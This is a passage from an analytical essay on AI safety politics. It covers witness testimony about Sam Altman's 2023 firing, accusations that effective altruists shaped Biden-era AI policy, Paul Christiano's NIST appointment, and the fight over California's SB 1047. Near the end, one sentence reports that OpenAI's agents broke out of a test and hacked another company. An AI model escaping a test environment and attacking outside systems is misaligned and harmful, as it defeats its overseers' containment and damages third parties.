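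McCauley came closest to linking the firing with the dangers of AI. She testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior managers. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them and were hearing that others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty. She described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". She also said that, after the firing, she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". This account is second-hand, but if it is true, the two men were calling the firing a coup while Andreessen and others on X were linking that word to effective altruism.

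Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he confirmed the accusations in his memo and said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He said he later signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

All these witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticised decision of their careers. Murati and Sutskever had both founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also had a great deal to lose by damaging OpenAI's chief executive, which makes his evidence against Altman more persuasive. He held a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, and he said in his deposition that he thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

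Altman took the stand the next day and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman described the days after his firing as a "fog of war" and said that he had gone back to "clean up a mess I didn't make", The Ringer (2026) reported. He compared his return to running into a burning building to save something he loved. In these answers, Altman explained why he fought to return but did not address the specific claims about the safety panel or about what he had told Sutskever about McCauley's opinion.

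### Honesty and safety under the board's duty

The witnesses disagree about whether safety was involved partly because they use the word differently, so all of them can be telling the truth. Murati meant that she had not been complaining about dangerous products. Sutskever and McCauley thought that a company building AGI could not be safe if its leader misled the people around him.

OpenAI's directors had to protect the charity's mission rather than shareholders' money, as directors of an ordinary company would, and they depended on Altman and his managers for nearly everything they knew about the company. A false statement about a safety review therefore damaged both their trust in him and their ability to carry out that mission.

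Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, made this argument without referring to effective altruism. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told people that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was core to the mission. He thought it was equally unacceptable for a chief executive to give the board incomplete or unreliable information. Schizer's opinion depends on facts that Molo still had to prove, and Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000 by then. But his view of a charity's duties is conventional, and a director could hold it without having any opinion about human extinction.

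The evidence so far suggests that the directors fired Altman because they did not trust him, and that this distrust mattered more to some of them than it would have to other directors because of what they thought AI might become. Sutskever shared that concern about AI, which makes it harder to attribute the concern to Toner's and McCauley's movement. The record is not enough to establish whether a board without those two would have fired Altman. Sutskever needed four votes, and directors who cared more about the share sale or Microsoft might have responded to the same complaints with a milder step, such as hiring an executive coach.

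### The verdict

Later in May an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. Its verdict did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had wanted $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts.

This did not clear Altman of the old board's accusations, though his supporters could reasonably call it a victory. Musk's lawsuit claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed a charitable purpose, and did not challenge the firing. The court could reject his claims without deciding whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023, whether they had been right to dismiss him, or what influence effective altruism had.

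## Safety proposals in Washington, December 2023 to 2024

Effective altruism was in the political news again a little over two weeks after Toner and McCauley left OpenAI's board. On 15 December 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for Politico, reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND, a large think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s, had accepted more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

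### RAND and the executive order

Bordelon reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. They had worked mainly on section 4, which required developers of very powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated these details in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the Washington Examiner, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had said at an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an important executive action due the following week.

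The suspicion about motives came from Matheny's and Alstott's backgrounds and from RAND's donors. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* quoted Bordelon's description of the two as "well-known effective altruists" who had worked together in Biden's White House before moving to RAND. Matheny also sat on the five-member trust that chooses part of Anthropic's board, until his term ended that month.

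Open Philanthropy's own records confirm that it gave RAND $5.5 million, which Matheny used to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October 2023. The two gifts add up to the $16 million that Cruz later cited. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for work on biosecurity. Matheny could spend all three gifts at his discretion.

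A RAND spokesperson played down the think tank's role but did not deny it, saying RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND research centre that Open Philanthropy helped fund, told VentureBeat that Bordelon had written in a "conspiratorial tone" about normal work, since RAND had advised policymakers for decades. Nevo said his centre had no direct part in the order. He added that the order's rules on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, repeated promises companies had made to the White House months earlier.

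RAND clearly influenced the order, and it had made some of its case in public. Alstott had testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, and Cruz complained that all six of Alstott's recommendations had ended up in the order. But none of these accounts contains evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for any of the recommendations. Its larger AI gift came in the same month as the order, probably too late to pay for much of the drafting. A more reasonable worry is that a rich donor, without telling its favourite experts what to write, can give them more staff and time than their opponents have.

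Sharon Goldman, the VentureBeat reporter who had written about the board's links to effective altruism before the firing, made the connection to OpenAI. She had just published an article on how AI companies protect their model weights, and after reading Bordelon she realised that several of her sources had ties to the movement. In a follow-up column she listed these ties, including a book club run by Anthropic's security chief. She noted that Altman's firing had recently put effective altruism in the headlines, and wrote that OpenAI's outside directors "all had EA connections", which was an exaggeration in D'Angelo's case.

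Nevo told her the pattern arose because effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some of them.

The article did not stop the order. Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. But by May 2026 his advisers were close to adopting many Biden-era policies, according to Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026).

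### The House letter to NIST

The day before Bordelon's RAND article, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, the federal standards agency, about its AI Safety Institute. The government had created the institute in November 2023 to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, led the group, which had three members from each party (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

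NIST planned to fund outside research through the institute, and the six members objected that it had not announced a competition for the money. They also wrote that AI safety research was often self-referential and had not been revised in response to criticism from outside experts. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) presented the letter as a request for details about funding and oversight.

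Politico connected the letter to a possible award to RAND, which turned a complaint about procedure into another story about effective altruism. The members' point about research quality applied to a small field in which many researchers shared donors and cited each other. But the point was about evidence, so NIST could address it with an open competition and outside reviewers, whatever the applicants believed about human extinction.

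The committee's own staffing is also hard to reconcile with the theory that Open Philanthropy had captured Congress. In October, Lazzaro had listed the House Science Committee among the offices where fellows paid by Open Philanthropy were working, but the committee's leaders still questioned an award that might have gone to a think tank Open Philanthropy also funded.

The signatories were not trying to close the institute. In February 2024 three of them, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a request for an extra $10 million to set it up (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Four senators from both parties had requested the same amount in January (Nextgov, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024). Three of the four, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, had fellows from the Open Philanthropy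 network in their offices, so a suspicious reader could suspect that the fellows influenced the senators' request. The House members' request is harder to explain that way, since they had just criticised the institute's spending plans.

In March Schumer announced up to $10 million for the institute. It is unclear what became of the possible RAND award. That September NIST gave $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a centre on AI testing, but there is no sign that this was the money the House members had asked about.

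### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 7 March 2024, the day of Schumer's announcement, Goldman reported that NIST staff were in revolt over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the institute. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Critics of Britain's AI taskforce had already cited his ties to effective altruism. At the institute he would design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security.

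VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* attributed its main claims to at least two anonymous sources, and no NIST employee made them on the record. The sources said that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign because they feared Christiano's beliefs would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said that officials had rushed him through the hiring process, and the appointment reportedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

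Goldman quoted one named expert, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden's order had given the institute. But Kaushik understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive. They were used to carefully measuring things that exist, and the institute was supposed to test general-purpose models for hypothetical dangers. He warned that it would be a shame if NIST lost its best scientists over the appointment. A scientist with no opinion about effective altruism could have been apprehensive about this kind of testing, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reported anger was about Christiano's beliefs and how much was about the new work.

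The article reminded readers of Bankman-Fried and described effective altruism as a movement that many people considered "cult-like". It did not mention Altman's firing, although Christiano had worked at OpenAI and Goldman had used the firing in two recent columns on the same theme.

Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, published on 16 April, she described him and four other new leaders as "the best in their fields". NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said they would help to establish the measurement science behind safe AI. Neither mentioned effective altruism or the reported revolt. Another appointee, the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich, had written a book criticising the power of big philanthropy, so the team is hard to describe as a group of Open Philanthropy loyalists.

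After the announcement, Ars Technica found no NIST employee who had publicly said they were thinking of leaving. The Commerce Department would not discuss staffing, so quiet resignations are possible. Ars Technica treated the staff opposition as rumour and called the VentureBeat report controversial, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. The Slashdot headline was less careful about Christiano's role, since he was to be head of AI safety under Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the institute.

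In August NIST (2024) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test their models. Christiano stayed on after Trump took office and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said that in his government role he would recuse himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

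### Senator Cruz's letters

Cruz began with the fellowships, writing to Raimondo on 1 July 2024 to ask who was doing the work that Biden's order required (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The White House said that agencies had completed every task due within 180 days, but they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that they were filling the gap with staff paid by outside groups, and he asked for names, duties and written agreements. He sent similar requests to three other agencies.

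Cruz's main sources were Bordelon's October 2023 article and a March 2024 New York Post report, whose headline said that effective altruists were "secretly" placing followers in the White House. Cruz named Dustin Moskovitz as a leader of the movement and said Moskovitz was paying officials' salaries. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy from inside the government to hold back competitors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024) made the same accusation in its headline, which did not mention effective altruism.

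Moskovitz is a private donor, not a large AI company, but he had a financial interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) noted that he was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The article also examined one case in detail, that of Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on loan from Georgetown University who had worked at CSET, the research centre funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

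In his September letter to RAND, Cruz accused the think tank of helping the administration censor social media, called NIST's AI safety standards "woke", and gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the executive order. Of the three letters, only this one mentions OpenAI's board. Cruz noted that McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND whom he called an effective altruism advocate, had left the board the previous November, and he offered this as evidence that RAND had close ties to big AI companies. He did not call the firing a coup, and his argument makes little sense if it was one, because McCauley would then have been OpenAI's enemy. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic.

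On 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, Cruz wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit based in Britain (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political work in the United States under the direction of a foreign principal, or largely with its money. Cruz said GovAI should have registered. It had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied officials, and that week it was holding a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

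His best argument was that GovAI ran its American branch from Britain and that the branch had only a "virtual office" in New York. He had little evidence of control by the British government beyond the conference and some research collaborations, and he gave no figures for foreign funding. He also claimed that GovAI seemed to focus on left-wing social policy, because its website mentioned unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Throughout 2023, critics on the left had accused researchers like GovAI's of neglecting those problems.

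Toner and McCauley had both served on GovAI's board, so it would have been easy to link the organisation to the OpenAI crisis. Cruz complained that most of GovAI's directors were foreign, but he did not mention either woman or effective altruism.

GovAI told FedScoop that it was strictly independent and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). The Justice Department did not immediately comment. Cruz had asked for documents by 12 December, when Garland had about five weeks left in office.

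### Washington coverage before and after the firing

The hostility predated the firing. Bordelon had published his first big article on Open Philanthropy's fellows five weeks earlier, on 13 October 2023, under the headline "How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington". TYT (2023), a left-wing online news show, discussed the billionaires behind the fellowships the same day. On the right, The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* said that rich companies were stoking fear of AI for profit. *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, a summary by an effective altruist, complained that Bordelon's article made the movement seem to be "extending shadowy tendrils into government policy".

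Politico had earlier published a similar story about a different billionaire, though effective altruism was not the issue. It reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in AI, had indirectly paid White House science staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), by a lawyer at a privacy group, discusses that report.

After the firing, the language became more conspiratorial. Bordelon wrote that "a small army of adherents" had descended on the capital and dominated its thinking about AI, and he quoted an unnamed biosecurity researcher who called the movement's funders "an epic infiltration". A February 2024 headline referred to "AI doomsayers". The October article was mainly about a foundation's money and the conflicts of interest it created, while some later coverage treated the believers themselves as the problem. But the change was limited, since headlines mentioned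 "billionaires" both before and after the firing, and Politico's London office was already writing about "doomers" in September.

Goldman's work shows the most direct effect of the crisis. She mentioned the firing in her December column and again in January in VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, where it helped explain why readers should care about a think tank's donors. Some of the people she interviewed disliked effective altruism. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, thought it offered moral cover for getting rich, though his company competed with Anthropic. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that officials had been fooled. He said the Pentagon had been working on AI risks long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington.

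The officials who attacked safety proposals rarely mentioned the firing, though it was recent, famous and easy to understand. The House members wrote about open competition and the quality of research, and Cruz brought up the board once in three letters. If the firing had turned Washington against safety proposals, these officials would probably have used it more. The crisis may still have made them warier without their saying so, but each already had other reasons to oppose the proposals.

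Cruz took some of his arguments from industry. To argue that Biden's order would keep new companies out of the market, he quoted a warning that Reuters had published on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed it and 18 days before Altman lost his job. He also cited a January 2024 Politico article that described an organised campaign to overturn the order.

Party politics explains much of the rest. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". Cruz's letters to RAND and Garland are mostly about censorship. Some Republicans still supported less partisan work on testing. In December 2024 the Commerce Committee sent the full Senate a bill on AI standards and evaluation. Its sponsors included the Republicans Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds (U.S. Senate, 2024). The session ended two weeks later without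 a vote on the bill.

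## California's SB 1047 and the charge of a hidden agenda, 2024

The most closely watched American fight over AI safety in 2024 took place in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies by the governor's count. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, test the models and let outsiders audit the work. Both houses of the legislature passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

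Wiener published a detailed outline of the bill in September 2023, two months before Altman's firing. He introduced the bill itself less than three months after Altman's return, which made it easy to mistake for a response to the crisis at OpenAI. He told the legal publication Lawfare that the idea came from dinners and salons where people from AI laboratories and start-ups discussed their work and worried that too much depended on companies' voluntary promises.

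### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Biden's executive order used the same computing threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would take on the same duties if doing so took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

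Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut the model down. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The public would get a redacted copy, and the state's attorney general could see the full document.

The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could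 find elsewhere.

From 2026, developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. They would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general. They could not stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The bill would also set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, and it included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

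The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, but only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Nobody needed the state's permission to train or release a model, so the bill was milder than the licensing system Altman had recommended to the US Senate in 2023. It was stricter than Biden's order, which required only reports.

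### Objections to the bill's contents

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, six months after the firing. Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed it since February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, but start-ups and their investors became vocal only around May. In June the start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter against it. The Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) remarked that the bill had met no major resistance until then. Resistance grew as people who feared for their businesses heard about the bill. If the OpenAI crisis had made safety legislation suspect in itself, resistance should have been strongest at the start, when memories were fresh.

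Their best argument concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. The bill would have kept the original developer partly responsible for modified copies unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Although its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), was favourable, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that other people could alter with very little data. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, but the company said that roughly 200,000 were enough to start changing a model's behaviour.

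Opponents also called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch" that would end open-source AI. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He pointed out that the requirement covered only copies that developers controlled, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. This answered the kill switch complaint but not the worry that developers would be held responsible for what strangers did with their models.

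Y Combinator had also claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required a company officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and Wiener correctly answered that perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued more carefully, in a letter of 2 August, that the officer would have to swear to estimates of how likely and how severe a catastrophe might be, on which honest experts could differ widely. Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, since the bill also allowed action against an imminent threat.

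Andreessen Horowitz's objection about start-ups was partly sound. Some young AI companies had raised well over $100 million, and the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, so the bill might eventually reach companies much smaller than Google. The firm also misread the bill when it claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to it. The duties fell on whoever had originally trained the model or fine-tuned it on a very large scale.

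Other critics thought the thresholds had no scientific basis, or that Congress should handle the matter. Zoe Lofgren, who had helped lead the House letter to NIST the previous December, made both points to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill later that month. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* reported that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the bill's intention but wrote that national security risks were "best managed by the federal government and agencies". Google and Meta also opposed the bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

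The Markup (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had barely discussed whistleblower protection in their long letters to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment on it.

### The August amendments

Wiener changed the bill substantially in August, and the changes closely match the objections to its contents. Lawmakers removed the penalty of perjury and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which Andreessen Horowitz had complained was missing. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care", a more familiar standard in negligence law. They also dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which the firm had said would have too much discretion. An existing state agency would write the rules instead, and the supervising board grew from five members to nine.

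Anthropic had asked for several of the changes. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said it was too early for such a law and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. Fortune (2024) reported that the company became more supportive after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Anthropic then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

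Some opponents had argued that the bill would hand the market to the big laboratories. That argument was hard to maintain after August, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all still opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported it but called the decision a "tough call", Digital Trends reported.

According to the same encyclopedia article, the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9 the next day.

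The amendment that removed the Frontier Model Division might also have reassured people who distrusted those who wrote the bill. Some critics suspected safety advocates of wanting jobs as regulators, and removing the division meant fewer such jobs. But Andreessen Horowitz had objected to the division for an ordinary reason, which was that a regulator able to change the scope of its own authority might later extend it to start-ups. The other August changes have no obvious connection with suspicions about motive.

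### Objections to the people behind it

Three outside groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they proposed the bill or helped to write it. They were Encode Justice, a youth organisation; Economic Security California Action, a progressive group; and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Critics focused on the lobbying arm, whose parent had published the 2023 statement on extinction and had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

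*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters connected with effective altruism (EA) by writing "EA just doing EA things", without making any claim about the bill.

Gorrell (2024) made a more specific accusation on 19 July in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, a story for the technology site Pirate Wires. The story revealed that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company called Gray Swan. The company sold safety tools that seemed likely to be useful in the audits the bill would require, so Hendrycks might have profited from a law his organisation had helped to write.

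Six days later Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on the bill, would not become a compliance auditor, and would not design its products to meet the audit requirements. To avoid even the appearance of a conflict, Hendrycks was giving up his whole stake and would advise the company without pay. The blog Astral Codex Ten valued the stake at about $20 million. Pirate Wires was reasonable to report the connection, and divesting was a suitable response. It is hard to believe that Hendrycks promoted the bill to make money if he gave up that much to protect it.

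The policy writer Dean Ball made the fullest argument about motive in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, also for Pirate Wires. He asked why Wiener would side with a small group of advocates against the technology industry in his own city. Ball attributed this partly to Wiener's ambition and partly to long acquaintance. Open Philanthropy had for years supported the campaign for more housing, Wiener's best-known cause, and had given $500,000 to a group that sponsored one of his housing bills.

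Ball thought the "doomers" who had drafted SB 1047 lived in a closed intellectual world. He borrowed the phrase "structurally power-seeking" from an OpenAI employee's post about the AI safety community, and argued that most of that community's policy proposals amounted to asking for control over AI. His argument is very close to the coup reading, but he didn't mention OpenAI's board.

Ball's evidence about housing grants shows how Wiener came to know some of these people but gives no reason to think they bought his opinion on AI. Ball also claimed that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed the bill. He ignored Economic Security California Action, which had contributed the idea for CalCompute, and the 32 senators who had voted for the bill.

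Polls also went against him, although the results depended on the wording. In a survey for the Center for AI Safety, 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test models for safety risks. Opponents published a poll whose wording the bill's supporters considered badly slanted. According to Astral Codex Ten, people from both sides then agreed on a fair description of the bill, and respondents supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

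Brian Chau, who ran Alliance for the Future, a group opposed to AI regulation, turned Lofgren's argument about the bill's content into one about motive. In his newsletter, From the New World, he quoted her objections on evidence, open source, thresholds and federal responsibility. He then offered to make "explicit" what he said she had implied, that the bill served "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of its sponsor. The lines he quoted did not imply this.

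Supporters also questioned their opponents' motives. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had written in Fortune that the bill would devastate open-source AI, and an article quoted by Astral Codex Ten complained that readers had not been told Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Her financial interest was as relevant as Hendrycks's, but neither showed whether the bill was good.

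Wiener mostly answered critics by explaining what the bill would do. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, addressed the suspicion more directly. Aaronson thought some opponents regarded the bill as a stalking horse for people who wanted to stop AI altogether, so its contents were irrelevant to these opponents. No amendment could satisfy someone who held that view. Aaronson answered that a person could support the bill without sharing the most extreme fears about AI.

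### References to November 2023

The main letters, articles and posts on SB 1047 contain only two explicit references to the OpenAI crisis, both written by supporters of the bill after the veto. In *Sad times for AI safety*, Aaronson wrote that many people now considered the old board "100% vindicated", because OpenAI was planning to free itself from its nonprofit. He regretted that the directors had not explained their concerns at the time. Astral Codex Ten noted in an aside that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who supported the bill, was married to Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman.

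Ball did not mention the firing, and neither did Tan in his remark about effective altruism. None of the seven main objections in Andreessen Horowitz's letter concerned the movement or OpenAI's board, even though Marc Andreessen had been among the first to treat the firing as an ideological battle. Goldman had brought up the firing in her columns the previous winter but left it out of her July article for Fortune, in which she described the movement as controversial. After the veto, Chau's newsletter listed Sam Bankman-Fried, along with Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, as the sponsor's disreputable connections.

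Some of the many social media posts about the bill no doubt also mentioned the board crisis, but opponents evidently did not think they needed the story. It may also have become awkward for them. Anyone who presented Altman as the victim of effective altruists would have had to explain why he was now on the same side as critics who had accused him of using regulation to crush competitors. By the summer of 2024, several safety researchers had also left OpenAI with complaints.

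Supporters drew on the events at OpenAI without mentioning the firing. The Assembly committee opened its June analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the most famous structure of that kind, and Toner and McCauley had recently drawn the same conclusion from its failure. In his July letter, Wiener warned that voluntary promises might change "as companies change leadership", which may have been a reference to Altman.

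In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (22 August 2024), former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly. OpenAI had told departing staff to sign away their right to criticise it or risk losing millions of dollars in shares. They also cited the early release of GPT-4 in India, one of the incidents that had troubled the old board, and quoted Jan Leike, who had resigned in May saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In November 2023 Leike had called for the directors to resign, so he was unlikely to have been defending them.

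Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required. They said the company's complaints "don't seem in good faith", and noted that Altman had repeatedly asked for regulation and now opposed it. The charge of inconsistency was fair, though a person can want federal rules and dislike a state law. Their evidence was much more relevant to the bill than who a sponsor's donors were, because it concerned how a company the bill would regulate had behaved when its promises were voluntary.

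### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large systems wherever they were used, even for basic functions. He wrote that any rules should follow evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

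Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that rules for California alone might well be justified. He did not mention effective altruism, the sponsors' donors or OpenAI's board. He praised the federal AI Safety Institute as an example of evidence-based work, although its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had been labeled a doomer. A governor who distrusted the bill because of its authors' ideology would probably not have chosen that example.

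Supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation. Aaronson called it disingenuous, and Astral Codex Ten pointed out that almost nobody had asked for stricter rules on small models. Opponents had feared that the bill would reach small developers, and supporters had been glad to exempt them. This is a good criticism of Newsom's first reason, but his demand for better evidence was a real objection that Lofgren and others had been making for weeks.

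If Newsom's stated reasons were a cover, his real reason was most likely pressure from donors and colleagues. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had publicly opposed it. Astral Codex Ten named the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as influential opponents. Conway, who had raised a lot of money to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote, apparently lobbied against the bill.

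Conway was also an ally of Altman, and Hoffman was a former OpenAI director. If the crisis influenced the governor's decision, it most plausibly did so through them. They could have told Newsom in private that the people behind the bill were the people who had nearly destroyed OpenAI, and his veto message would not show it. There is no evidence that they did, and even the bill's angriest supporters blamed the veto on money and ambition.

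Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight, told Mission Local in September 2026 that they did not regret opposing the bill, even though OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test that summer and hacked another company. Khanna still thought that the federal government should regulate such systems. Wiener said of the fight, "We were called ‘doomers’ and ‘decels’". Such insults were common and probably encouraged some people to oppose a bill they had not read, but the legislature amended it in response to complaints about its terms, and those complaints could have given the governor enough reasons for a veto. The clearest practical result of the attacks on motive was that Hendrycks gave up his shares.

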